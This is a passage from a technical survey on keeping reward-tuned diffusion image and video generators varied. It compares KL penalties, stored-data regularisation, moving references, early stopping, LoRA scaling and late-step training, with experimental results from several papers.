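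The two directions also differ when a model is too simple to match its target. If the target has two peaks and the model can have only one, a reverse-KL fit covers one peak, while a forward-KL fit covers both and the gap between them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this trade-off with bigram models, which choose each symbol based only on the one before. KL-penalised training at β = 0.02 gave valid outputs 99.6% of the time but ended far from the target distribution, with a forward KL of 5.86. The best forward-KL fit in the same family was much closer, at 0.95, but only 43% of its outputs were valid.

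In reward tuning, the direction of the KL also changes the target, but GX-Chen and colleagues argue that it affects variety less than the penalty's strength and the reward gaps do. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues instead that researchers have neglected a remedy for collapse because they habitually use reverse KL in language models. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because GX-Chen and colleagues' argument is about where training would end, and forward KL also changes which images contribute a gradient during training.

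Experiments outside image generation have had mixed results on whether forward or reverse KL works better. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL worked better for a small language model learning mathematics, probably because forward KL kept its answers more random than was useful. In robot control, *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (2024) found forward KL better. The mathematics result is weak evidence against forward KL for image generators, because their developers may want the extra randomness.

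### Training on stored data

Ye and colleagues' method, data-regularized diffusion reinforcement learning (DDRL), uses the forward KL. Apart from a constant, KL(q‖p) is minus the average of log p(x) over images from q, so reducing it means making those images more probable under the tuned model. Pretraining already does this. For whole denoising paths, the forward KL reduces to the standard diffusion loss,

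wₜ ‖ε̂(x̃ₜ, t, c) − ε‖²

where x̃ₜ is a stored image mixed with noise ε, and wₜ is a weight for each step. If the model begins to lose night scenes, its predictions on noisy night scenes get worse and the loss rises, whether or not it has generated a night scene recently. The stored images can be real ones or samples that the base model made in advance, so training needs no reference network in memory.

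Simply subtracting this loss from the reward would give the forward-KL optimum from the previous section, β q(x) / (Λ − r(x)). To get the reward-weighted distribution instead, DDRL first transforms the reward. With Z as the normalising constant of that distribution, the objective for one prompt is

−Z Σ p(x) exp(−r(x)/β) + Σ q(x) log p(x)

Setting its derivative with respect to p(x) equal to a multiplier μ, which enforces that the probabilities sum to one, gives

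−Z exp(−r(x)/β) + q(x)/p(x) = μ

With μ = 0, this becomes p(x) = q(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z, which does sum to one. So the optimum is the reward-weighted distribution, with the stored data in place of the base model.

However, Ye and colleagues left out the transformation when they trained their models. They added the diffusion loss to an ordinary policy gradient with group advantages, so the theorem does not apply to those models. This may be better for variety, because without the transformation the optimum concentrates much more slowly as β shrinks, although dividing by each group's standard deviation also changes the effective β from prompt to prompt.

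Most of the experiments used Cosmos2.5, NVIDIA's video generator, in versions with 2 billion and 14 billion parameters. The smaller version was trained on 256 GPUs and the larger on 1,024, and the project used about a million GPU hours. Ye and colleagues compared DDRL with Flow-GRPO, which has a reverse KL penalty, and DanceGRPO, which has none and starts all of a prompt's videos from the same noise. After 256 iterations, voters preferred the base model's videos to those from either Flow-GRPO or DanceGRPO. DDRL's videos won 32% of their comparisons with the base model's and lost 16%.

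For the main comparison, every method was trained for only 128 iterations, to avoid the worst of the baselines' reward hacking. Fifteen people, about half of them co-authors of the paper, cast some 9,600 blind votes. With the smaller model, text prompts and a reward called VideoAlign, DDRL led the base model by 22.9 percentage points, DanceGRPO by 10.5 and Flow-GRPO by 6.7. DanceGRPO had the highest reward, 0.72 against DDRL's 0.60, but its gains came from visual and motion quality, while its score for following the prompt fell. DDRL won the vote in all eight combinations of model, reward and task. With the larger model its lead was only 3 to 13 points, perhaps because all methods trained at a lower learning rate.

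The test on images is closer to the subject here. Ye and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text legibly, using samples from the base model as the stored data. They compared checkpoints with similar accuracy, 0.82 for DDRL and 0.85 for Flow-GRPO. The base model's accuracy was 0.57. Flow-GRPO tended to simplify the picture and put a large caption in the middle, and voters preferred DDRL by 22 points. On ImageReward, which was held out from training, DDRL scored 1.14, Flow-GRPO 1.03 and the base model 1.13. A score for single images cannot detect collapse, although Ye and colleagues take such scores as evidence of preserved diversity.

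The data determine how much variety the diffusion loss protects and which variety survives. A large video collection usually has one clip per caption, and a model that produced only that clip for each caption would have a very low loss. Variety within a prompt then has to come from what the network learns across similar captions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates how a forward-KL fit to new data can also make the model's earlier behavior less likely. Training on several stored base-model samples per prompt would address both problems, but it would tie the tuned model to the base model's faults.

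Stored images can make training worse if they are scored in the same groups as the model's own images. In *RefMix*, Kim, Simon and colleagues (2026) experimented with DiffusionNFT, which generates images, adds fresh noise to them and trains the network's velocities toward the better-scoring ones. They stored 48 base-model images per prompt and put 18 of them into each scored group of 24. PickScore fell from 22.4 to 19.7, text-rendering accuracy fell from 0.93 to zero, and the images became less varied. The stored images' scores stayed the same while the model's own scores rose, so the stored images increasingly received negative advantages, and training pushed the model away from them. DDRL avoids this problem because its stored images never receive an advantage.

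### A moving reference with a fixed anchor

*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the complaint that the base model is out of date. Its method, CRD, trains the model so that differences in β log(p/q) match differences in reward, as PRDP does. CRD compares each image with the group average instead of comparing images in pairs, and minimises the squared error. To estimate log(p/q) for a finished image, it adds noise to the image and compares the two networks' errors in predicting the velocity.

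The reference q in this ratio is a running average of the model's recent weights. The estimates would become noisier as the model moved away from a fixed reference. But if the average follows the model too closely, p and q become nearly equal and the ratio contains nothing to learn from. Zhu and colleagues therefore update the reference slowly and generate the training images from a separate average. When they let the reference follow quickly, the reward rose faster, but the images turned into plain text on flat backgrounds.

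A second penalty holds the model near the original base model:

r · β₀ · ‖v − v_base‖²

Here v and v_base are the two networks' velocities, β₀ is a fixed strength and r is the image's raw reward, between 0 and 1. The penalty is therefore weighted nine times as heavily for an image that scores 0.9 as for one that scores 0.1. This lets the model change low-scoring images freely and restrains it most on high-scoring ones, where reward hacking is the main danger. Fan, Wei and colleagues also adjust the penalty automatically in *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*, because any fixed strength either limits the reward or risks hacking.

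Zhu and colleagues use a stronger version of the base model than usual as the anchor, computing v_base with classifier-free guidance. Most generators use this technique, which computes one velocity with the prompt and one without it, and exaggerates the difference. CRD trains without guidance to save time, but the anchor uses it because the unguided base model makes much poorer images. Guidance usually reduces variety, however, so the anchor can preserve at most the narrower variety of the guided model.

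Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was tuned on text rendering and on GenEval, an automatic check of objects, counts, colours and positions. ImageReward was held out for evaluation.

| Method | GenEval | ImageReward after GenEval training | Text accuracy | ImageReward after text training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.97 | −0.81 |
| Flow-GRPO with KL | 0.95 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
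| CRD | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

CRD and Flow-GRPO with an ordinary penalty toward a fixed base model both avoid the damage that DiffusionNFT does to the held-out score, and Flow-GRPO does slightly better on these numbers. CRD's main advantage over Flow-GRPO is faster training. When Zhu and colleagues added the reward-scaled penalty to DiffusionNFT, GenEval scores stayed high and the sample images had fewer blank white backgrounds, which suggests that this penalty accounts for much of CRD's protection against the damage.

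### Limiting how far the reference moves

In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2026) move the reference in larger jumps, replacing it with a copy of the current model every 16, 32 or 64 training steps. They use Diffusion-DPO, which trains on pairs of images that people have compared and needs no separate reward model. Its loss is lower when the tuned model favours the preferred image more strongly than the reference does. Each replacement removes the lead the model had built up over the reference, so training pushes the model to build a new one. With no limit on this process, prediction errors grew and image quality broke down.

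They therefore stop replacing the reference once its divergence from the base model passes a threshold. Their formula for the divergence reduces to the rise in the denoising loss on a sample of preferred images, which is nearly the same quantity that DDRL penalises. Ye and colleagues independently noticed that a rise of more than 10% in this loss usually meant that a model's outputs were hacked.

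On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the limited moving reference raised PickScore from 21.36 to 21.88 and ImageReward from 0.32 to 0.58. The ImageReward gain is more convincing, because Kang and colleagues trained their model on the same collection of comparisons that was used to train PickScore. They did not measure variety. Resetting the reference to the base model at the threshold, instead of freezing it, gave a PickScore of only 21.50. GARDO also resets its reference during training.

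### When each reference is narrower than the last

Zhu and colleagues work out what repeated updates do in an ideal case, where training reaches its optimum before each one. Every round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so after K rounds

p(x) ∝ q(x) exp(K r(x)/β)

with q still the original base model. Ten rounds at β = 0.03 thus have the same result as a single round at β = 0.003. In the earlier example with rewards of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.10, the shares of the two good images go from 58% and 42% after one round to 88% and 12% after six, and 97% and 3% after ten. The penalty hardly registers this. In the sixth round the divergence from the latest reference is only 0.006, while the divergence from the base model has reached 0.73.

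In Kang and colleagues' experiments, weakening the penalty did not have the same effect as moving the reference. Cutting the penalty weight β to a fifth while keeping the reference fixed slightly lowered PickScore. But their runs stopped far short of the ideal optimum, so the result does not show that a moving reference would keep more variety in the long run.

The formula predicts no loss among equally rewarded images, but real training can still lose some of them, and a moving reference then makes the loss hard to reverse. Suppose night scenes have fallen to one in a million when the reference is updated. Returning to the even split would have reduced the penalty to zero before the update, but afterward it would raise the reverse KL to 6.2. The forward KL does not help if its images come from the new reference, because they contain almost no night scenes. Liu and colleagues saw variety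 shrink steadily during GRPO, so each later copy is likely to be a narrower reference than the one before. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that continued training on a model's own samples can narrow its variety, and suggest adding a penalty like DDRL's, computed on stored data.

In Kim and colleagues' RefMix, the frozen base model instead runs the first of ten denoising steps for 18 of the 24 images in each group, and the current model finishes them. These 18 images therefore start from the base model's range of layouts but score well enough to be competitive within the group. Kim and colleagues measured variety as average pairwise distance in the feature space of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network. At the same reward as ordinary DiffusionNFT, RefMix had 12% more variety on PickScore, 44% more on GenEval and 40% more on text rendering. These gains depend on using the base model for the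 opening steps when generating images, not only in training. When the tuned model ran every step, RefMix raised the GenEval score from 0.72 to 0.77, but variety fell from 0.100 to 0.076.

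## Stopping early and scaling the tuned weights down

A developer must choose the strength of a KL penalty before training starts, and trying another value requires another run. Early stopping and LoRA scaling need only one run and no penalty. Early stopping goes back to a checkpoint, a copy of the weights that the training program saved before the images became alike. LoRA scaling keeps the final weights but multiplies the LoRA addition by a number below 1. Both methods produce a model somewhere between the base model and the collapsed one.

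### Choosing a checkpoint

Images can improve before they collapse, as in the animal-prompt runs of Clark and colleagues, so a run is likely to pass through a checkpoint with much of the improvement and most of the variety. The trained reward cannot be used to find that checkpoint, because it usually keeps rising throughout the collapse. In *ReDiF*, Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025) ran into this problem when they used reinforcement learning to train a generator to reproduce, in a few denoising steps, the images it normally needed many steps to make. Their reward, which measured how closely the two versions' images matched, kept rising after quality had levelled off, so they set the length of training by a held-out FID score instead.

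*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the pattern in language models, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the result as a gold score that rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the base model and then declines. While the score is rising, the first quarter of the divergence therefore brings about half of the gain, which favours stopping early.

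The 2022 experiments also varied the strength of the KL penalty. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, so the penalty worked much like early stopping. This agrees with what Liang and colleagues observed in image generators, but disagrees with Flow-GRPO's finding that the penalty and early stopping are not equivalent. However, the gold score doesn't measure variety, which can differ greatly between models at the same divergence. For example, a model that keeps only one composition in ten has moved by log 10, and so has a model that keeps all ten but only the most colourful tenth of each.

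The held-out signal therefore has to measure the failure it is meant to catch. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) uses other preference models to check for loss of meaning, and average LPIPS and DreamSim distances to check for loss of variety. A held-out reward often rises and then falls, so its peak is a natural place to stop. Variety mostly falls throughout training, so the developer has to decide how much of it to give up. Suppose the held-out reward peaks at step 3,000, when the model has lost 40% of its variety, but the step-2,000 checkpoint has nine-tenths of the held-out gain and has lost only 15%. The earlier checkpoint is then a better choice for someone who wants several images to pick from.

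The checkpoints of an unpenalised run also form a trade-off curve between reward and diversity, and a penalty is worth adding only if it reaches points above that curve. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu and colleagues compare methods in a similar way. They pair checkpoints with nearly equal reward and compare their DreamSim diversity, or match on diversity and compare reward. Since exact matches are rare, they choose checkpoints of their own method that score slightly higher on the matched measure, so the advantage they report is conservative.

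### Turning the LoRA weights down

LoRA scaling changes the weights of each tuned layer to

W = W_base + α′·BA

where α′ = 0 gives the base model and α′ = 1 the fully tuned one. The developer can choose α′ after training, and a user could change it from one image to the next. Clark and colleagues suggest using it much as people already use guidance strength.

The scaled model is a new network, not a mixture that runs the base model part of the time. If the LoRA change is small enough that the network's output changes in proportion to it, the noise prediction for a given noisy image lies a fraction α′ of the way from the base model's prediction to the tuned model's. The squared difference used as a KL penalty is then multiplied by α′², which reduces it to 56% of its full value at α′ = 0.75 and to 25% at α′ = 0.5. Larger changes don't follow this rule, although Clark and colleagues' sample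 images do change smoothly from the base model's look to the tuned model's. They used α′ = 0.75 for a model trained on a weighted mix of three rewards. Their models trained on HPSv2 alone and PickScore alone, shown at full strength, had lost diversity and photorealism.

Their training already pulled the model slightly back toward the base through weight decay, which shrinks every trained LoRA weight a little at each step. With the settings of their large runs, weight decay alone would shrink each matrix by about 4% over 10,000 steps and the product BA by about 7%. Multiplying by 0.75 is a much stronger restraint.

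### What the rank restricts

Low rank might seem to prevent collapse by itself, since it leaves so few weights to train. But the rank limits how many independent directions a layer's change can have, not how large the change is. Even rank 1 can remove variety. Take a direction v of length 1 in the layer's input, and set A = vᵀ and B = −W_base v. The layer then computes

W_base (x − v(vᵀx))

which no longer depends on anything the input contains along v. If that direction carried the difference between day and night scenes, both now produce the same output.

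Low rank also does little to stop a model from learning its reward. In *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025), an image generator's mean reward stayed between 70.6 and 71.0 in one setting and between 71.5 and 71.8 in another as the rank rose from 4 to 10. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on mathematics with GRPO. The model scored 79.3% at ranks 1 and 4, 73.1% at rank 64, and 4.7% at rank 128, where training broke down.

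Very few experiments vary the rank and also measure variety. *AutoRefiner* (2025), which studies video, reports that reward-trained LoRA made the videos for one prompt markedly more alike, but it compares ranks only on quality scores. Liu and colleagues saw variety fall both at rank 8 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and at rank 32 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but those runs differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of rank.

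*Noise Hypernetworks* (2025) varied the rank while tuning SANA-Sprint, a fast image generator, directly on a reward. With one sampling step, the GenEval score was 0.59 at rank 8, 0.65 at rank 16, 0.68 at rank 64, and 0.67 at rank 128. The order should have been the opposite if a small rank protected a model from overfitting its reward. The tuning did harm the model with four sampling steps, lowering its GenEval score from 0.73 to 0.62.

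Khazrak, Nejad and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA Rank Trade-offs in Diffusion Model Fine-Tuning*, compared LoRA ranks from 2 to 32 in ordinary training, without a reward, on small photographs. Ranks 4 and 8 had the best FID, but the differences may be noise. Doubling the length of training worsened the FID at rank 4 from 124.1 to 130.9, a change equal to most of the original spread between ranks.

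LoRA of any rank may still restrain a model more than training every weight would. Tighkhorshid and colleagues varied how tightly their algorithm clipped its updates and found that FID stayed stable with LoRA but depended strongly on the clipping with full training.

### A comparison on a held-out reward

Clark and colleagues compared LoRA scaling, early stopping and a KL penalty as remedies for reward hacking. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 for 10,000 steps with rank-32 LoRA weights and evaluated it with PickScore. One training run was enough to test many values of the scaling factor α′ and many checkpoints, while each KL strength required training a separate model. LoRA scaling generalized to PickScore better than either alternative.

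A held-out reward is a demanding test because little of the gain on the training reward carries over to it. When Clark and colleagues trained a model on PickScore, its HPSv2 score rose by 0.018, less than a quarter of the gain from training on HPSv2.

The comparison is a weak test of KL penalties in general. The penalty tested here compared the two networks' noise predictions only at the last denoising step, when the composition has taken shape, whereas DPOK applies its penalty at every step. The two reward models also start from the same pretrained network, OpenCLIP-H, so an image that exploits a flaw they share would score well on both. PickScore, like any reward that scores images one at a time, cannot measure a loss of variety.

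### Scaling as a penalty on the weights

Clark and colleagues arrived at LoRA scaling by experiment. Jena and colleagues give it a theoretical interpretation, in which the scaled weights solve a penalised training problem. Let f(θ) be the training loss, which is minus the expected reward, for weights θ. Suppose training has reached a minimum at θ* = θ_base + θ_LoRA. The slope is zero there, so close to the minimum f looks like a bowl:

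f(θ) ≈ f(θ*) + (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)

The matrix H, which is the Hessian up to a factor of one half, gives the bowl's steepness in each direction. Now add a penalty for distance from the base model, weighted by the same matrix:

α (θ − θ_base)ᵀ H (θ − θ_base)

At the new minimum the gradient of the sum is zero, so

H(θ − θ*) + αH(θ − θ_base) = 0

and this holds when

θ = (θ* + αθ_base) / (1 + α) = θ_base + θ_LoRA / (1 + α)

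The solution is LoRA scaling with α′ = 1/(1 + α), where α is the penalty strength. For example, α = 1/3 gives α′ = 0.75, the value Clark and colleagues used.

Under the quadratic approximation, the reward lost by scaling the tuned weights down grows with the square of their distance from θ*. At α′ = 0.75, a quarter of the way back to the base model, the predicted loss is only a sixteenth of the gain from tuning.

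| Penalty strength α | LoRA scale α′ | Reward gain kept | Squared distance from the base kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1/3 | 0.75 | 94% | 56% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 44% | 6% |

If this were accurate, a moderate reduction in α′ would gain much and lose little. However, Jena and colleagues state their lemma for an ordinary quadratic penalty, α‖θ − θ_base‖², which treats all weights alike, but prove it for the penalty weighted by H, which has a different solution. Under the ordinary penalty, a direction with steepness h keeps a fraction h/(h + α) of its change. At α = 1, a direction with h = 10 keeps 91% and one with h = 0.1 keeps 9%, while LoRA scaling keeps 50% of both.

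The ordinary penalty thus mostly undoes changes that hardly affect the trained reward, and some of the lost variety may come from those changes. LoRA scaling instead reduces every change by the same proportion. In a flat direction, where h = 0, the weighted penalty is also zero, so the scaled weights are only one of many solutions.

Early stopping behaves more like the ordinary penalty. In the bowl, plain gradient descent moves faster along steep directions: by the time a direction with h = 10 has covered 90% of its distance, one with h = 0.1 has covered about 2%. At the same distance from the base, early stopping should therefore lose less trained reward than scaling. This is consistent with Clark and colleagues' result, which concerned a held-out reward, and the slower changes may improve images in ways that barely affect the trained reward. Their optimiser, AdamW, also adjusts the step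 size for each weight separately, which reduces the difference in speed between steep and flat directions.

The assumption of local convexity is harder to defend. Under it, f curves upward around θ*, but the derivation relies on f curving upward all the way back to the base model, which may lie far outside that region. As a one-dimensional example, let s run from 0 at the base model to 1 at the tuned model, and let the share of the reward gain at s be 3s² − 2s³. This S-shaped curve rises slowly at first, fastest at the halfway point, and levels off at s = 1. The loss is convex near the tuned model, as Jena and colleagues require, but only down to s = 0.5.

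Near s = 1 the loss matches a bowl of steepness 3, so the penalised loss is

−3s² + 2s³ + 3αs²

For α below 1, the true minimum is at s = 1 − α. At α = 0.1 this is 0.90, and the formula 1/(1 + α) gives 0.91. At α = 1/3 the true minimum is at 0.67, but the formula gives 0.75. At α = 1 the true minimum is the base model itself (s = 0), but the formula gives 0.5. The formula is therefore reliable for α′ close to 1 and can fail badly below that. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum. Jena and colleagues trained each model for a fixed four hours, which doesn't guarantee that.

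### Comparing the methods on variety

Jena and colleagues also ran the experiments missing from Clark and colleagues' comparison, and measured variety among other things. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion XL on PickScore and on HPSv2, using 50,000 prompts and training through only the last of 25 denoising steps. For each of the four model-reward pairs, they tried eight KL strengths: 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50. Each run took four hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 32 GPU-hours, so the sweep took 256 GPU-hours per pair and about 1,000 in total.

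Stable Diffusion XL produced its best images at a penalty strength of 10, but Stable Diffusion 1.4, the smaller model, broke down at that strength and did best at 0.1. A strength that works for one generator may therefore be useless for another. According to the theory of the reward-weighted distribution, a stronger penalty should bring the optimum closer to the base model, which makes good images, so the breakdown must come from the training process. The cause may be that a large penalty weight makes the updates too big for the learning rate, which Jena and colleagues held constant in all runs.

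They compared the KL penalty and LoRA scaling with a method of their own, annealed importance guidance (AIG). It works during generation and combines the noise predictions of the two models:

ε̂ = γ ε̂_base + (1 − γ) ε̂_tuned, where γ = 1 − ((T − t)/T)ᵖ

Here t counts down from T at the first step to 0 at the end. With p = 2, the base model's share γ starts at 1, is 0.75 halfway through, and falls to 0.36 when a fifth of the steps remain. The composition therefore comes from the base model in the early steps, and the tuned model adds its style in the late steps. Jena and colleagues illustrate the idea with a toy distribution that has two clusters. Sampling from a very noisy point could end in either cluster, but sampling from a nearly clean point always stayed in one. The KL penalty and LoRA scaling don't distinguish between early and late steps, which Jena and colleagues regard as the main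 weakness of both. AIG slows generation because it has to run both models whenever both have a share.

The evaluation measured variety by generating 50 images for each of 40 complex prompts and comparing them with the base model's images by FID, recall and spectral distance. It measured reward on separate sets of prompts. Varying each method's settings traced a curve of the trade-off between reward and variety.

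| Trained reward | AIG | KL penalty against LoRA scaling |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Best trade-off on both generators | LoRA scaling tended to do better |
| HPSv2 | Best, by a smaller margin | KL penalty seemed to do better |

On PickScore, LoRA scaling nearly matched AIG in FID but had low recall and a larger spectral distance, especially on Stable Diffusion XL. Its images stayed fairly close to the base model's overall but covered less of their range, and FID alone would have understated that loss.

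The reversal on HPSv2, reported in the paper's supplement, makes it hard to rank the two methods in general. Clark and colleagues also trained on HPSv2 and preferred LoRA scaling. Both groups let the KL penalty's gradient act only through the last denoising step, so their penalties were much the same, and the difference more likely comes from what they measured. Clark and colleagues measured how well the gain carried over to PickScore, while Jena and colleagues measured how much of the base model's variety remained. LoRA scaling may be better at limiting reward hacking on HPSv2, and the KL penalty better at preserving variety. Each KL point also comes from a separate training run, so some of the reversal could be due to chance.

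Jena and colleagues asked 36 people to compare sets of nine images from AIG and from the unregularised tuned model, and collected more than 1,500 votes. Depending on the generator and reward, people found AIG's set more varied in 77% to 87% of comparisons. This confirms that people can see the collapse and that AIG reduces it, but the study did not include the KL penalty or LoRA scaling, so it does not show that AIG works better than either of them. Jena and colleagues also left early stopping out of their trade-off curves, although they could have plotted a curve for it from the checkpoints of their unpenalised runs without further training.

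More recent work on few-step generators reports a clearer advantage for penalising the output. In *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation*, Jacq, Couairon and colleagues (2026) tuned image generators that make a picture in two or eight steps and plotted reward against FID. When they used DRaFT, varying the LoRA scale alone gave much worse images than keeping the best scale and adding a squared penalty on the difference between the tuned and original networks' outputs. The two methods can therefore be used together.

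Jacq and colleagues warn, however, that a squared penalty can itself reduce variety if the network adds random noise of its own. The average squared distance from a fixed target equals the variance of the output plus the squared distance between its mean and the target, so a network can lower the penalty by making its output less random. In the experiments by Clark and colleagues and by Jena and colleagues, the networks return one fixed noise prediction for each noisy picture, so their penalties do not have this side effect.

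## Restricting reward training to the late denoising steps

LoRA scaling and the ordinary KL penalty restrain a tuned model at every denoising step. If the early steps determine the composition and the late steps only add detail, a developer could restrict reward tuning to the late ones. Images for one prompt would then keep their varied layouts and still gain the finish that reward models score highly. Annealed importance guidance applies this idea during generation, and several methods build on it during training.

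### Why composition comes first

Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, explain the order through spatial frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and areas of colour, and high frequencies carry edges and texture. In natural images the power at frequency k falls roughly as 1/k^α, while random noise has the same power at every frequency. In a flow-matching model, with t again running from 1 (noise) to 0 (image), the signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

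SNR(k) = ((1 − t)/t)² / k^α

If α = 2, a typical value for photographs, and k is in suitable units, signal and noise are equally strong at t = 1/(1 + k). This happens at t = 0.5 for a broad shape with k = 1, but only at t = 0.09 for a texture with k = 10.

Experiments support this account. In *TempFlow-GRPO*, He, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran a deterministic sampler with random noise added at only one step, and generated 24 images for each of 200 prompts. PickScore varied most when the noise was added during the first three steps, and hardly at all when it was added at the seventh to ninth.

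Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024), in *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning*, ran a reward-tuned model for the early denoising steps and then passed the noisy image to the base model to finish. In this small test of 15 sampling paths, most of the difference that tuning made to the final image came from the early steps, and switching models halfway through changed little. This suggests that reward tuning has most of its effect, both wanted and unwanted, in the early steps.

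### Gradients, updates and sampling

Methods restrict reward training to the late steps in different ways. In DRaFT's truncated form and in ReFL, the tuned model generates the whole path, but the reward's gradient passes back through only one or a few late steps. Other methods update the model only on steps after a chosen point, and some of these start the training path at that point from a noised image. Both kinds of training can still change the finished model's behavior at the early steps, because the model uses the same weights at every step.

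Using the tuned model only for the late steps avoids this problem. If the base model runs the early steps at generation time, the noisy images at the handover have exactly the base model's distribution, so the tuned model can reduce variety only in the remaining steps.

The LoRA-switching test by Clark and colleagues, described earlier, shows that training through only the last denoising step also changes the model's behavior at earlier steps. If it had changed only the end of the process, switching on the LoRA weights for the last two steps would have produced nearly the full effect, but it took at least the last 10 to 20. In the reverse test, they used the LoRA weights for the opening steps and the base model for the rest, and having the tuned weights active early helped there too.

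Truncating the gradient therefore does not protect composition by itself. The evidence is sample images, which don't measure how much variety was lost at each stage. Clark and colleagues also found that the gradient through the last step was nearly orthogonal to gradients through stretches longer than 30 steps. The changes at early steps are thus probably a side effect of sharing weights, and quite different from those that training through the whole path would have produced.

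### Handing over from the base model

In *ImageReFL*, Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025) first tried combined generation on models trained with ordinary ReFL. This method uses the base model's noise predictions until a chosen step and the tuned model's from then on. It runs only one model at a time, whereas annealed importance guidance gradually blends the predictions of both. Switching later gives more variety and less reward, so a user can choose the balance without retraining.

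The ReFL models still had to run at least half of the steps to produce high-quality images. This fits Clark and colleagues' result, since a model that has learned to make its improvements early has less to offer late. Sorokin and colleagues therefore devised a training method, also called ImageReFL, that teaches the model to make larger changes near the end:

1. Take a real captioned photograph and add noise up to an intermediate step.
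2. Let the tuned model denoise it from there, and score the result.
3. Send the reward's gradient back through the final prediction only, as in ReFL.
4. Add the ordinary denoising loss on the same photograph.

In ImageReFL, every fourth training step is an ordinary ReFL step that starts from pure noise. Without these steps and the denoising loss, the model overfitted badly. The denoising loss serves the same purpose as the stored-data penalty in DDRL, so ImageReFL both limits which denoising steps get reward training and pulls the model toward real images.

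The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL, with HPSv2.1 (an updated HPSv2) or PickScore as the trained reward and 40 denoising steps. Diversity is the average distance between five images for one prompt in the feature space of an earlier DINO network than the one Kim and colleagues used. These are the results for Stable Diffusion XL, with ImageReward as the held-out reward:

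| Method | Steps run by the tuned model | HPSv2.1 training: reward | Held-out | Diversity | PickScore training: reward | Held-out | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 40 | 39.31 | 1.48 | 0.153 | 24.71 | 1.38 | 0.122 |
| ReFL with AIG | Blended | 37.48 | 1.30 | 0.233 | 24.30 | 1.12 | 0.206 |
| ReFL with combined generation | 20 | 37.02 | 1.45 | 0.232 | 24.45 | 1.36 | 0.217 |
| ImageReFL | 5 | 37.00 | 1.52 | 0.212 | 24.60 | 1.42 | 0.209 |

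Combined generation raised diversity by about half with one reward and three-quarters with the other, while the held-out score fell by only 2%. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the tuned model ran 30 of the 40 steps, diversity rose by 22–28%. The AIG baseline, apparently annealed importance guidance, reached similar diversity with a clearly lower held-out score, but Sorokin and colleagues ran it at only one setting, so the comparison does not cover its whole trade-off curve. The tables also omit the base models, so they do not show what share of the original diversity any method kept.

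ImageReFL had the best held-out score in all four combinations of generator and reward, but it was never more diverse than ReFL with combined generation. On Stable Diffusion XL it was less diverse, even though the base model ran 35 of the 40 steps. Protecting the composition evidently does not preserve all the variation that the diversity measure captures. A model trained to make large changes in five steps can still push every image toward the same colours and textures.

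Twenty participants cast 4,800 votes on rows of images, and ImageReFL beat ReFL on diversity with a win rate between 69% and 77%. It also won on attractiveness in three of the four combinations of base model and reward, all except Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on HPSv2.1.

The main drawback is memory use. Sorokin and colleagues trained the generator's full weights, so generation needs two complete copies of the network. LoRA nearly eliminates the extra memory, as it does for the KL penalty.

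### Moving the starting point

Hierarchical Reward Fine-tuning (HRF), from Barceló and colleagues, limits which denoising steps each update covers, but the tuned model still runs every step at generation time. During training, HRF adds fresh noise to several copies of a finished image, up to an intermediate step, and the model denoises each copy to the end. The DDPO update covers only the steps after that starting point. The copies share whatever structure survived the noise, so differences in their rewards come mostly from finer details.

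The starting point is drawn from a window that moves along the denoising process. With steps numbered from 0 at the noisiest to 40 at the finished image, the standard windows are steps 8 to 12, 18 to 22 and 28 to 32. Calling this late-step training is a bit misleading, because training from the first window covers everything after roughly the first quarter of the process. The last eight steps are updated with every window. A second version, HRF-D, tries every starting point and picks the one with the largest reward gain after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the original image.

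Barceló and colleagues tuned a celebrity-face generator that takes no prompt, using rewards for a high LAION aesthetic score, a large compressed file size and a small compressed file size. They computed Vendi scores from 2,142 faces, so the scores measure variety across the model's whole output.

| Reward and measure | Base model | DDPO | HRF | HRF-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 5.11 | 5.55 | 5.18 | 5.41 |
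| Vendi score | 10.34 | 4.55 | 9.89 | 9.59 |
| File size, larger is better | 17.3 | 21.6 | 23.8 | 38.8 |
| Vendi score | 10.34 | 8.63 | 9.84 | 10.30 |
| File size, smaller is better | 17.3 | 5.3 | 8.4 | 5.2 |
| Vendi score | 10.34 | 13.04 | 11.92 | 12.80 |

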